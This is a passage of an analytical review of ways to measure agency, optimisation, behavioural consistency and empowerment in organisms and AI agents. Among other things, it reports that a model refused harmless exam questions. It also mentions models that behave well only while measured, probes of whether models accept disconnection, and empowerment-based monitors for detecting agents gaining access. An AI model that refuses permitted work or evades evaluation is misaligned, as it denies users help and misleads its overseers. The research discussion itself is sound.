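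Comparing outcomes with and without the system can also miss a real optimiser. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while the champion Shin Jinseo stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, but he is plainly not trying to lose. One commenter replied that if Filan cared only about his side winning, he would be optimising poorly by not handing over to the champion. But Filan doesn't know the champion is there, and the commenter admitted that a definition based on results has trouble with mistaken agents.

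Filan thinks that agency is a fact about a system's mechanism, and that a good definition would let someone detect optimisation by reading an algorithm. He wants this because one purpose of the definition is to avoid running dangerous systems, and a perturbation test requires running them. In a later review of his post, he wrote that he knew of no definition that met this standard.

### Living cells against a random walk

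Biologists have begun to put numbers on a similar comparison with chance. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, define search efficiency as the number of powers of ten by which an organism beats a blind search:

$$K=\log_{10}\frac{\tau_{\text{blind}}}{\tau_{\text{agent}}}$$

Here τ is the expected amount of resources needed to reach the goal, not a trajectory. A *K* of 0 means the search is as efficient as chance, and each one-point increase divides the resources needed by ten.

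Their first case is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls towards a chemical signal. It takes around 100 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, about ten cell lengths. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a cell wandering at random would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which gives a *K* of about 2.2. They note that another standard formula for the random walk halves that time and lowers *K* to between 1.9 and 2.0.

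The second case is a flatworm, the planarian *Dugesia japonica*. Barium chloride destroys its head within three days, but after 37 days in the same solution the worm has a new head that tolerates barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts behave differently in the new head. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours, and calculate that a blind search would take 1.9 × 10²⁰ years. The worm's *K* is therefore about 21.

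They call this baseline extremely conservative, but it assumes that the worm learns nothing until all ten changes are right. If each right change instead helped a little by itself and the other cells copied it, ten rounds would be enough, because 100,000 cells can give each of the 2,700 transcripts dozens of trials in every 30-hour round. Ten rounds take 12.5 days, a third of the time the worm took, and *K* would fall from 21 to −0.5. Nobody knows whether single changes help in this way, but the figure of 21 assumes that they don't.

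Keeping partial successes is powerful even without any foresight. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) compares random search for a sequence with a search that keeps each correct change. With *b* possible letters and *L* letters to change, the expected times are

$$T_{\text{random}}=b^L,\qquad T_{\text{ordered}}=\frac{L}{p}-(L-1),$$

where the changes must come in a fixed order and *p* is the chance of making the next one on each try. For ten letters from an alphabet of four, with *p* at 0.01, random search takes about a million tries and the ordered search takes 991. That is a *K* of 3.0, higher than the amoeba's, for a process that never looks ahead. With twenty letters *K* rises to 8.7, although the procedure is the same.

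The measure does even worse on a control case, a grain of sand 10 micrometres across sinking through water. By the standard formulas for sinking and diffusion, the grain falls 100 micrometres in about one second, but without gravity it would take over 200,000 seconds to wander that far. This gives it a *K* of about 5.3, which means its advantage over chance is a thousand times the amoeba's. Including gravity in the blind search for sand would bring the grain's *K* down to zero, but someone would have to decide that gravity is part of the sand's circumstances while the amoeba's response to the signal is part of the amoeba, and the formula provides no rule for deciding that. Chis-Ciure and Levin do warn that *K* is only as good as its random baseline.

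Comparing an organism with the best possible performance gives a very different impression from comparing it with chance. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (2026) discusses an analysis by Henry Mattingly and colleagues of how the bacterium *E. coli* follows chemical gradients. They found that the cell transmits only about 1% of the information that reaches it through arriving molecules. A cell can do far better than a random walk and still fall far short of the physical limit, so comparing it with a random walk isn't enough to judge how good it is.

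### Agents that nobody can predict

Writers who take unpredictability as the mark of an agent seem to contradict all of this. Besides the argument from universal computers, Azadi offers a more intuitive reason. Some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them step by step. If an agent is such a process, an observer has to let it act to see what it does.

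Azadi's formal definition doesn't capture this idea. It requires that, for almost every input *i*,

$$K(P(i)\mid i)\ \ge\ \text{Time}_P(i)-c,$$

where the left side is now the length of the shortest program that turns the input into the output of process *P*. But *P* has a program of its own, and this does the job for every input. The left side can therefore never be much longer than that one program, while the running time can grow without limit. Rule 110, a cellular automaton that Azadi uses as an example of irreducibility, fails the condition once it runs for long enough. The informal claim may still be right about many agents, because a process can have a short description and no quick way to compute its result.

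Kapelko takes from Azadi the requirement that a history become ever more complex. The random walker meets it almost perfectly, since each toss adds one bit that no description can leave out. A thermostat's record of switching on and off may also meet it if the weather is random enough, although the novelty comes from outside the thermostat. Defining agency as a tendency to surprise one's surroundings has the same weakness, because a siren that goes off at random would surprise the neighbours more than most people do.

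These claims are mostly compatible with predictable results, because they concern a different quantity. Incompressible histories have high path entropy, H(τ), while the passenger's confidence depends on low outcome entropy, H(O). The driver can have both, as long as only the choice of route is unpredictable.

Azadi also applies undecidability to outcomes by giving the agent the goal of running an arbitrary computation until it reaches an accepting state. No general method can determine whether the agent will succeed. This difficulty comes from the task and would be the same for any system that carried out the computation faithfully, so it gives no reason to doubt that the car will reach the airport.

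A more serious conflict concerns goals, because the passenger can predict the arrival only by knowing where the driver means to go. If the driver freely chose a new destination every morning, a stranger who had to guess it would find the outcome as unpredictable as the path. Recovery from disturbance, such as the car returning to its route after a road closure, would still be informative, but the stranger would have to infer the destination first.

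### Verdicts on the test systems

Measuring outcomes and disturbing the system give better verdicts than counting likely paths.

| System | Undisturbed result | After a disturbance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Certain | Lands wherever we have moved it | Fails, unless the target is just "the ground" |
| Random walker | About 1.1 bits, all of it luck | Wanders on from its new position | Fails, correctly |
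| Thermostat | At least 3.3 bits | Brings the room back to 20° | Passes |
| Rock in the pipe | 10 bits, if one rock in a thousand would fit | Stays out once we remove it | Fails, correctly |
| Cheese-seeking mouse | 1 bit for each success | Returns to the cheese | Passes |

The change makes the most difference for the mouse, whose trajectory constraint for a single move was 0 bits. If the outcomes are ranked as "cheese" and "no cheese", each success scores 1 bit, whichever way the mouse went. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time averages 0.8 bits and one that guesses averages 0.5, so the experimenter needs many trials to tell them apart.

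It is less clear whether the thermostat should pass. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* sees nothing mysterious in the driver or in Kasparov, because every control system, including a thermostat, produces a steady result through varying actions. This is a good reason to think that these measures detect control, but it gives little support to the idea that all control is agency.

A language-model agent with fixed weights is well suited to a perturbation test. An evaluator can start it repeatedly from the same point, delete a file it has just written or make a tool return an error, and check whether it still finishes the job. It can pass despite its fixed weights because it can react to what it reads. Optimisation power is harder to apply, since random tokens would almost never produce a working program and any success would score an enormous number of bits. A weaker model is a more sensible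 baseline, but the score then depends on how capable that model is. If it succeeds once in sixteen attempts, a success by the stronger agent scores 4 bits, but if it improves to one in two, the same success scores only 1 bit.

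## How repeatable the behaviour of AI models is

The closest thing to a test of trajectory constraint on AI models is to give a model the same task many times and see how much the runs differ. This can be done without the model's token probabilities or a baseline distribution, but the tester has to decide what counts as the same behaviour, because runs can differ in wording, actions or outcomes. Two runs of a coding agent might describe a bug in different words and open files in a different order, yet produce fixes that pass the same tests.

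### Wording, actions and outcomes

Wording is the least useful of these, since two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the other two. They compare actions by how often each type occurs in a run, and by how many edits turn one run's sequence of actions into another's. For outcomes, they take the share of runs *p* in which an agent succeeds at a task, and average over *T* tasks:

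$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Succeeding in four runs out of five gives 0.36.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task from two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. All the models had low outcome consistency. Five runs are too few to say much about a single task, because an agent with an even chance of success would average 0.2 on this formula instead of 0. The agents chose similar types of action from run to run, but the order varied more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have several ways to solve a problem.

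Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, which in theory leaves only one possible path. The runs still differed, because rounding errors can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A calculation that gives such a model the maximum trajectory constraint therefore applies to an idealised version of the model rather than the one people use.

Comparing actions also counts a good alternative route as an inconsistency. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) avoids this by having a second model read the transcripts of two runs and judge whether they reached the same outcome. The judge isn't given the correct outcome, so two runs that make the same mistake still count as a match.

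### Splitting error into bias and variance

In a paper from January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI models fail in the same way each time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal would, or differently each time. They divide a model's error into two parts. *Bias* is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and *variance* is the scatter of individual answers around that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance as a share of total error:

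$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

The sums cover all questions. A score of 0 means every error is consistent, and a score of 1 means none is.

Suppose a model answers two questions 30 times each, and we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It gets question A wrong every time and question B right 24 times.

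| Question | Average score | Error | Bias² | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.16 |

The error-incoherence is 0.16/1.2, or 0.13. With this kind of scoring, that is the chance that if we pick one of the model's 36 wrong answers at random, another run on the same question would be right.

Now suppose a better model always gets A right and does as well as the first model on B. Error falls from 1.2 to 0.2, but error-incoherence rises from 0.13 to 0.8 because the consistent errors on A have disappeared. The better model is no more erratic on either question, so a rise in error-incoherence doesn't by itself mean that behaviour has become less predictable.

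The result also depends on how finely we describe an outcome. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly compare probabilities over the options, using the same formula as for the walker's trajectory constraint. A model that always picks the wrong option B therefore has less variance than one that spreads its wrong answers among B, C and D. For coding, they record only which tests each attempt passes, so thirty different broken programs that fail the same tests count as perfectly consistent.

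### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge, they took three samples with each of ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes to the prompt. They also ran agents 30 times on each of 500 software bugs from SWE-bench, and asked questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected.

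The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since superseded all of them. Across these tasks, error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. On one question about disconnection, which the researchers chose for its unusually high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every sample.

Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain the link between longer reasoning and error-incoherence. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length of reasoning. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a question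 is hard for the model, rather than the cause of its inconsistent answers.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on the easiest questions. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. As models grew, bias fell at a similar rate in every group, while variance fell more slowly on hard questions.

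Some of the consistency on easy questions could come from mistakes in the answer key. The calculation assumes the key is correct, so where it is wrong, a model that always answers correctly appears to make the same error every time. Such mistakes do occur. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24.

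Averaging several answers reduces variance without changing bias. Hägele and colleagues tested this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, and found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged. In the example above, averaging eight answers to question B would cut its variance from 0.16 to 0.02 and leave its squared bias at 0.04. An agent acting in the world can rarely average over attempts, because it usually can't undo one before making the next.

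Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to pursue a goal by imitating a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that larger networks learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps.

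### What the Hot Mess results show about goals

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the ratio doesn't support this. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence close to 1, yet it would hardly ever miss its target, whatever that target was. RobertM also objects to treating bias as misalignment, since a small network can miss the lowest point for lack of ability. Similarly, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question has high bias, but the likely reason is a lack of knowledge.

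In the discussion of RobertM's post, one of the paper's authors agreed that the word "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". Another reply defended the findings and argued that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. RobertM answered that such a model could behave well while anyone was measuring it. He is right, because a repeated test can only show what a model does under the test's conditions.

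They also disagreed about whether larger models make less consistent errors, and the evidence from real language models is mixed. RobertM pointed out that in another family of models, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. The reply was that two of the paper's three kinds of evidence show more capable systems making less consistent errors. But one is the experiment with tiny networks, and the other is a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence.

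The finding about length of reasoning is stronger. One commenter called it obvious because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks, but that alone doesn't explain why variance rose more steeply than bias, which also rose, on questions that took more reasoning. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better explanation. A short argument may justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. The spread would then be a property of the questions, and splitting the answers at the median length would not rule this out.

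### Easy questions, right every time

More recent models do well on a single try but less well when they have to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

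Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times. If a model is right *c* times, the chance that four runs drawn from the six are all right is

$$\text{pass}^4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, the chance that four of those runs, picked at random, are all correct is 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance of sixteen right answers out of sixteen. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter test. The gap was wider for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

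Even 86% is much higher than it would be if mistakes were random. A model that got each answer right 97% of the time, independently of the others, would get sixteen in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall on the stricter test came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right on some runs.

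The best model's errors were the most repeatable. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of questions right on one try and 97.9% right at least once in four tries, so trying again hardly ever helped. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, the figures were 68.7% and 83.6%. This fits the earlier finding that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions, although Kelly and colleagues did not calculate error-incoherence.

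Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had made at least one model fail, so these percentages don't describe everyday use. Misread pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. People got 91% of the original questions right on one attempt. The exam tests single replies without tools, so it measures the reliability of perception and reasoning more than anything specific to agents.

### Bi-predictability

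Another approach measures regularity within a single run. Hafez and colleagues use *bi-predictability* to mean *P*, the score that was higher for a double pendulum than for trained controllers. *P* is the information that state and action share with the next state, divided by the sum of the three entropies, H(S) + H(A) + H(S′).

The ratio can't exceed ½ because the shared information is at most the next state's entropy, H(S′), and also at most H(S) + H(A). These two limits add up to the denominator, so the smaller of them is at most half of it.

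Hafez and colleagues say that agency lowers the ratio's ceiling. In a steady system, where H(S′) equals H(S), varied actions do lower it by adding to the denominator, but random actions lower it as much as deliberate ones do.

Hafez and colleagues do not treat a low *P* as enough for agency. They require that the state not fully determine the action, that the action affect the next state, and that there be a difference between forward and backward uncertainty:

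$$\Delta H=H(S'\mid S,A)-H(S,A\mid S')=H(S')-H(S,A)$$

The measured difference was −0.56 for the simulated runner and about zero for the pendulum. The pendulum has no actions, so its difference is H(S′) − H(S), which compares the entropy of a series of measurements with that of the same series one step later. This would be close to zero for any steady physical system. In a steady system with actions, the difference is −H(A|S), so the third condition only repeats the first. The random walker in its corridor meets all three conditions, since each step depends on a coin toss and changes its position, so the test wrongly counts it as an agent.

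The score is more useful as an alarm. Hafez and colleagues disturbed the trained runners in eight ways, such as changing gravity or adding noise to their observations. An alarm built from *P*, ΔH and the two uncertainties detected 89% of 168 disturbances, while an alarm based on the runners' reward detected 44%. The combined alarm took a median of 42 measurement windows to respond, compared with 184 for the reward alarm. It had an advantage because any one of its four signals could set it off.

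They also applied the score to conversations in which a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, talked with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. The score, calculated from how often each token appeared, shifted whenever they inserted a contradiction, a change of topic or an irrelevant remark. It correlated with a measure of similarity between texts in 29 of 34 test conditions, but with another model's rating of quality in only 15. It seems to be better at detecting breaks in the pattern of a conversation than at detecting bad answers.

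### Lookup tables and agents with many routes

A lookup table that stores one reply to each question is perfectly repeatable in wording, actions and outcomes. Its error-incoherence is 0 if some of its replies are wrong, and undefined if they are all right, because the score divides by the error, which is then zero. An agent that picks at random among 16 equally good ways to fix a bug acts differently from run to run, but fixes the bug each time. The table is therefore more repeatable than the agent when measured by actions, but equally repeatable when measured by outcomes.

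Another commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that players who randomise for good reason, such as a perfect rock-paper-scissors player, would also count as incoherent. Looking at outcomes instead of actions doesn't fully solve this, because the perfect player still wins some games and loses others. We would have to average over many games to see that an opponent can't exploit this player.

Comparing an agent's behaviour across different tasks is one way to look beyond stored replies. Banerjee and Raichura (2026) did this in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, using 9,191 recorded attempts at software tasks by six older systems. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its length and its share of editing steps, and trained a model to predict success from them. They then compared attempts by how much each feature contributed to the prediction.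 On a scale where 1 means identical, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.81 for repeated attempts at one task and 0.83 across all its attempts. An agent built on the largest Llama model scored 0.35 for repeated attempts and 0.07 across all attempts, so it was fairly repeatable on any one task but had no stable approach across tasks.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the 12 features directly, all six systems scored between 0.28 and 0.54, and the Claude and GPT models no longer formed a separate group from the Llama agents. The Llama agents also shared the same supporting software, which may explain some of the difference. Banerjee and Raichura also point out that an agent that fails in the same way on every task is perfectly consistent.

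Disturbing the task is a better way to expose a lookup table, because the table has no entry for situations that nobody stored. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random with a probability of 0.2, and most models succeeded nearly as often as before. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning hurt performance more, by an amount that varied widely between models.

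## Empowerment: how much a system's actions can change its future

Empowerment measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later observes. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure very different kinds of control with a single quantity. Their examples, as listed in *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013), include money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the concentration of sugar around a bacterium. Unlike optimisation power, empowerment can be measured without choosing a target or ranking outcomes.

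### Actions as messages

The formula comes from the theory of communication. Noise on a telephone line limits how much of a message gets through, and engineers call the most that a line can carry its *channel capacity*. Empowerment treats a sequence of actions as the message and a later observation as what arrives at the other end. For *n* actions starting from state *s*, it is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n\mid s).$$

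The mutual information is the number of bits that the final observation gives about which actions the system took. It depends on how often the system takes each sequence of actions, so we try every possible distribution over the sequences and keep the highest value, regardless of how the system usually behaves. Salge and colleagues add that the influence has to be causal, so an experimenter must either set the actions or rule out a common cause of the actions and the observation.

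Without randomness, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the system can reach and tell apart. The first demonstration used a maze where an agent could step north, east, south or west, or stay put. Five moves in a row allow 3,125 sequences, but many end in the same place. On an open floor the agent can reach 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits. At the closed end of a long, narrow corridor it can reach only six, which gives 2.6 bits.

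Random outcomes don't increase empowerment. If every action sends the agent to a random square, the agent could end up anywhere but has 0 bits of empowerment. Causal path entropy, by contrast, counts open futures whether or not the agent's actions select among them.

### A mouse on ice

Suppose a mouse chooses between left and right on an icy floor. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. If it chooses left with probability *q*, it ends up on the left with probability 0.25 + 0.5*q*. Writing *H*(*x*) for the entropy of a two-way choice with probability *x*, the information is

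$$I=H(0.25+0.5q)-H(0.75).$$

| Chance of choosing left | Chance of ending up on the left | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.19 bits |
| 80% | 65% | 0.12 bits |
| 100% | 75% | 0 bits |

The information is highest when the mouse chooses each side equally often, so its empowerment is 1 − *H*(0.75), or 0.19 bits. This is low because the mouse gets where it wants three times out of four, but would get there half the time by chance. On a dry floor, its empowerment would be 1 bit.

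The calculation doesn't include the cheese, so the mouse's empowerment is 0.19 bits whether it wants the cheese, doesn't want it or is asleep. The ice can still help detect agents, but only in a different kind of test, where we change how slippery the floor is and check whether the mouse adapts.

### Possible, believed and actual control

Calculating the figure of 0.19 bits requires knowing how slippery the floor is. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) calls empowerment *objective* when it is calculated from the environment's true probabilities, and *subjective* when it is calculated from the agent's beliefs about them. A mouse that thinks the icy floor is dry has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and 0.19 bits of objective empowerment.

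Wilson and colleagues also distinguish *potential* empowerment, which assumes that the agent is free to choose any action, from *actual* empowerment, which takes its preferences into account. They borrow Polani's example of a footballer who could send the ball almost anywhere. In front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one option, so actual empowerment is much lower than potential empowerment. *True empowerment* would account for both the agent's preferences and its mistaken beliefs, and so measure what the agent can really do, but they have no procedure for calculating it.

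They do calculate subjective potential empowerment in a simulated T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm holds cheese and the other gives a shock, with both arrangements equally likely, and an arrow at the cue points to the cheese. Once the agent goes left or right, it stays there and sees the same thing whatever it does.

At the start the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Left and right each offer an even chance of cheese or shock, so the agent can't predict any difference between them and has only two distinguishable options. After visiting the cue, it can bring about the cheese, the shock or another look at the arrow, so it has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In either arm it has 0 bits, even in the one with the cheese.

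Wilson and colleagues interpret these values as intermediate, high and low agency. They suggest that only physical restraints can control a system with 0 bits, whereas controlling a highly empowered one requires influencing its preferences. But a single agent passes through all three levels in two moves and ends with no agency because it reached its goal. Its knowledge and location changed, while its goal and its way of making decisions stayed the same.

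The values also depend on what counts as an observation. In the version of this maze in the software package pymdp, the agent also observes its own position. Every action then leads to a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

### Control that nobody uses

As *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, empowerment depends on the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not on the policy. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one, even if nobody drives it. A robot with 16 buttons in front of it, each of which turns on a different light, has 4 bits of empowerment even if it never presses any of them. That may be more than a chess grandmaster has alone in an empty cell.

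*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a hiker to illustrate the difference between having control and using it. Standing on a peak, she can take any of several trails down, so her potential empowerment is high. Her *effective empowerment* is how much information her actual choices carry about where she ends up. She would maximise potential empowerment by climbing to the peak and staying there, but to maximise effective empowerment she would have to walk down different trails on different days.

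A system's empowerment often falls when it uses the control it has. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimated the potential empowerment of a simulated four-legged robot as it played with a ball. The estimate rose as the robot approached the ball, dropped sharply when it kicked the ball away, and rose again as it walked back. A robot arm had less empowerment while it carried a block through the air than just after putting it down, because it had to keep its gripper closed. If these estimates were used to measure agency, the four-legged robot would count as most of an agent just before it kicked the ball.

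Researchers have long hoped that empowerment would at least show how well prepared an agent is for tasks it doesn't know about yet. Ji and colleagues proved that, in environments with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a minimum level of adaptation to a later task, provided that the task is equally likely to reward any kind of outcome. They also proved that the guarantee fails when states vary continuously or when some kinds of reward are likelier than others. A control that provides more bits of empowerment isn't always more useful. For example, a dial with a million distinguishable settings that affect nothing else provides 19.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for a switch that cuts the power to a city.

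### Estimating empowerment from an AI agent's text

Counting reachable outcomes isn't practical for a language-model agent, which may never see the same web page twice. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, ICML 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents read and did.

Each data point consists of an observation, the agent's next action, and an observation from a randomly chosen later moment, usually soon afterwards. A language model turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a small network compresses it to 32 numbers. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" should therefore end up with similar numbers, whereas a program that counts exact strings would treat them as different states.

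Next comes *contrastive* training, in which the system learns to pick the real later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other runs. It learns to do this in two ways, once from the present observation alone and once from the observation and the action together. Each way produces a score for how well a later observation *o*\* fits. EELMA's estimate is the average difference between the two scores:

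$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[f(o,a,o^*)-f(o,o^*)\big]\approx\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(o^*\mid o,a)}{P(o^*\mid o)}\right]$$

If knowing that the agent clicked "buy" raises the probability of a confirmation page from one in eight to one in two, that data point contributes 2 bits. The calculation does not use goals or rewards.

Song and colleagues first checked EELMA on two games simple enough for them to calculate empowerment directly. In one, GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes. In the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. EELMA's ranking of the states by empowerment closely matched the directly calculated ranking, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. An agent shut in by immovable boxes had very low empowerment, one with a way out had more, and one that could push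 the boxes had the most.

They also reworded the game states in many different ways, and two of their results for Tower of Hanoi in this test are inconsistent unless they were calculated with different weights on the states. They report a typical error (the root mean square) of 0.127 bits per state, but also an average estimate of 0.025 bits when the true average was 0.295. With the same weights, the root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the error in the average, which is 0.27 bits. The results for the grid don't have this problem.

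Empowerment depended on how Song and colleagues set up the agents. When they stopped asking models to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in Tower of Hanoi. Letting agents remember their last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in Tower of Hanoi.

### Results from web browsing and customer service

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The newest, o3, came out in April 2025, and developers have released several generations of models since. The results are therefore better evidence about the measure than about how empowered current agents are.

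Song and colleagues compared empowerment with discounted reward, which gives less credit for slower successes. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. Their published averages don't seem to support figures that high. On both the GitLab and Reddit sites, o3 earned more reward than GPT-4o-mini but had lower empowerment, and with only four models a single reversal of this kind limits a rank correlation to 0.8. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. The Reddit results show how far empowerment can be from success:

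| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |

The most successful model had the lowest empowerment of the three. Qwen also did badly on the Reddit tasks, but had about as much empowerment as o3 and GPT-4o-mini. In about 40% of its runs it left the test site for outside pages, such as the real Reddit, which gave it more places to go but didn't help it do the tasks. On the shopping site, empowerment had no clear relationship with reward, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

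The second benchmark, τ-bench, has agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Qwen2.5 on it. On airline tasks, where the models passed 28% to 34% of the time, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did reward. On retail tasks, where they passed only 3% to 7% of the time, smaller models had more empowerment. The smaller models made up tool calls, which returned different error messages, and this made their later observations easy to predict from their actions.

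Simpler measures of variety did worse. The entropy of the states an agent visited had a rank correlation of −0.71 with reward on τ-bench, compared with 0.71 for empowerment, although both figures come from only six data points.

EELMA looks more promising for finding important moments within a run. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so an agent had to find the username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs, and GPT-4o-mini never did. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. Mutual information can't be negative, so the second estimate is off by at least 0.09 bits. Still, a monitor that reacted to jumps in empowerment might detect an agent gaining access to something without needing a list of forbidden actions.

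A low score doesn't show that an agent lacks options. Garg and colleagues stress that effective empowerment is only a lower bound on the maximum, because it depends on the policy that produced the data. When they adapted EELMA's contrastive method to records of simulated robots, the estimates captured the broad pattern but were noisy. Their own method uses the records to train an imaginary policy to maximise empowerment. This method produces more sensible maps of a maze, with high values at junctions and low ones in dead ends. But they had to judge the maps by eye, since nobody can calculate the true values, and they haven't tried the method on text.

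### Why a deterministic agent scores zero

The formula behind EELMA has a consequence that Song and colleagues don't discuss. Suppose an agent always takes the same action in a given state. Anyone who knows the state then already knows the action, so learning the action doesn't change the prediction. The two probabilities in the formula are equal, their ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The agent's effective empowerment is therefore exactly zero, however much it changes the world. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) gives the general limit:

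$$I(A;S^*\mid S)=H(A\mid S)-H(A\mid S,S^*)\le H(A\mid S)$$

An agent can't have more effective empowerment than there is uncertainty about its next action. Suppose a mouse on a dry floor can see whether the cheese is to the left or the right. If it always goes towards the cheese, its effective empowerment is 0 bits. If it does so 80% of the time, it has 0.72 bits, and if it ignores the cheese and moves at random, it has 1 bit. Its score therefore falls as it gets better at finding cheese. Wilson and colleagues accept a similar result for their T-maze, where an agent that loves cheese always visits the cue and then the cheese, so its actual empowerment is 0.

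Looking further ahead helps with the random mouse. In a long corridor, the first of ten random steps gives only 0.08 bits of information about the mouse's final position, because the later steps obscure most of its effect. But it doesn't help with the perfect mouse, which still scores 0 bits because its first step adds no information beyond what its surroundings already give.

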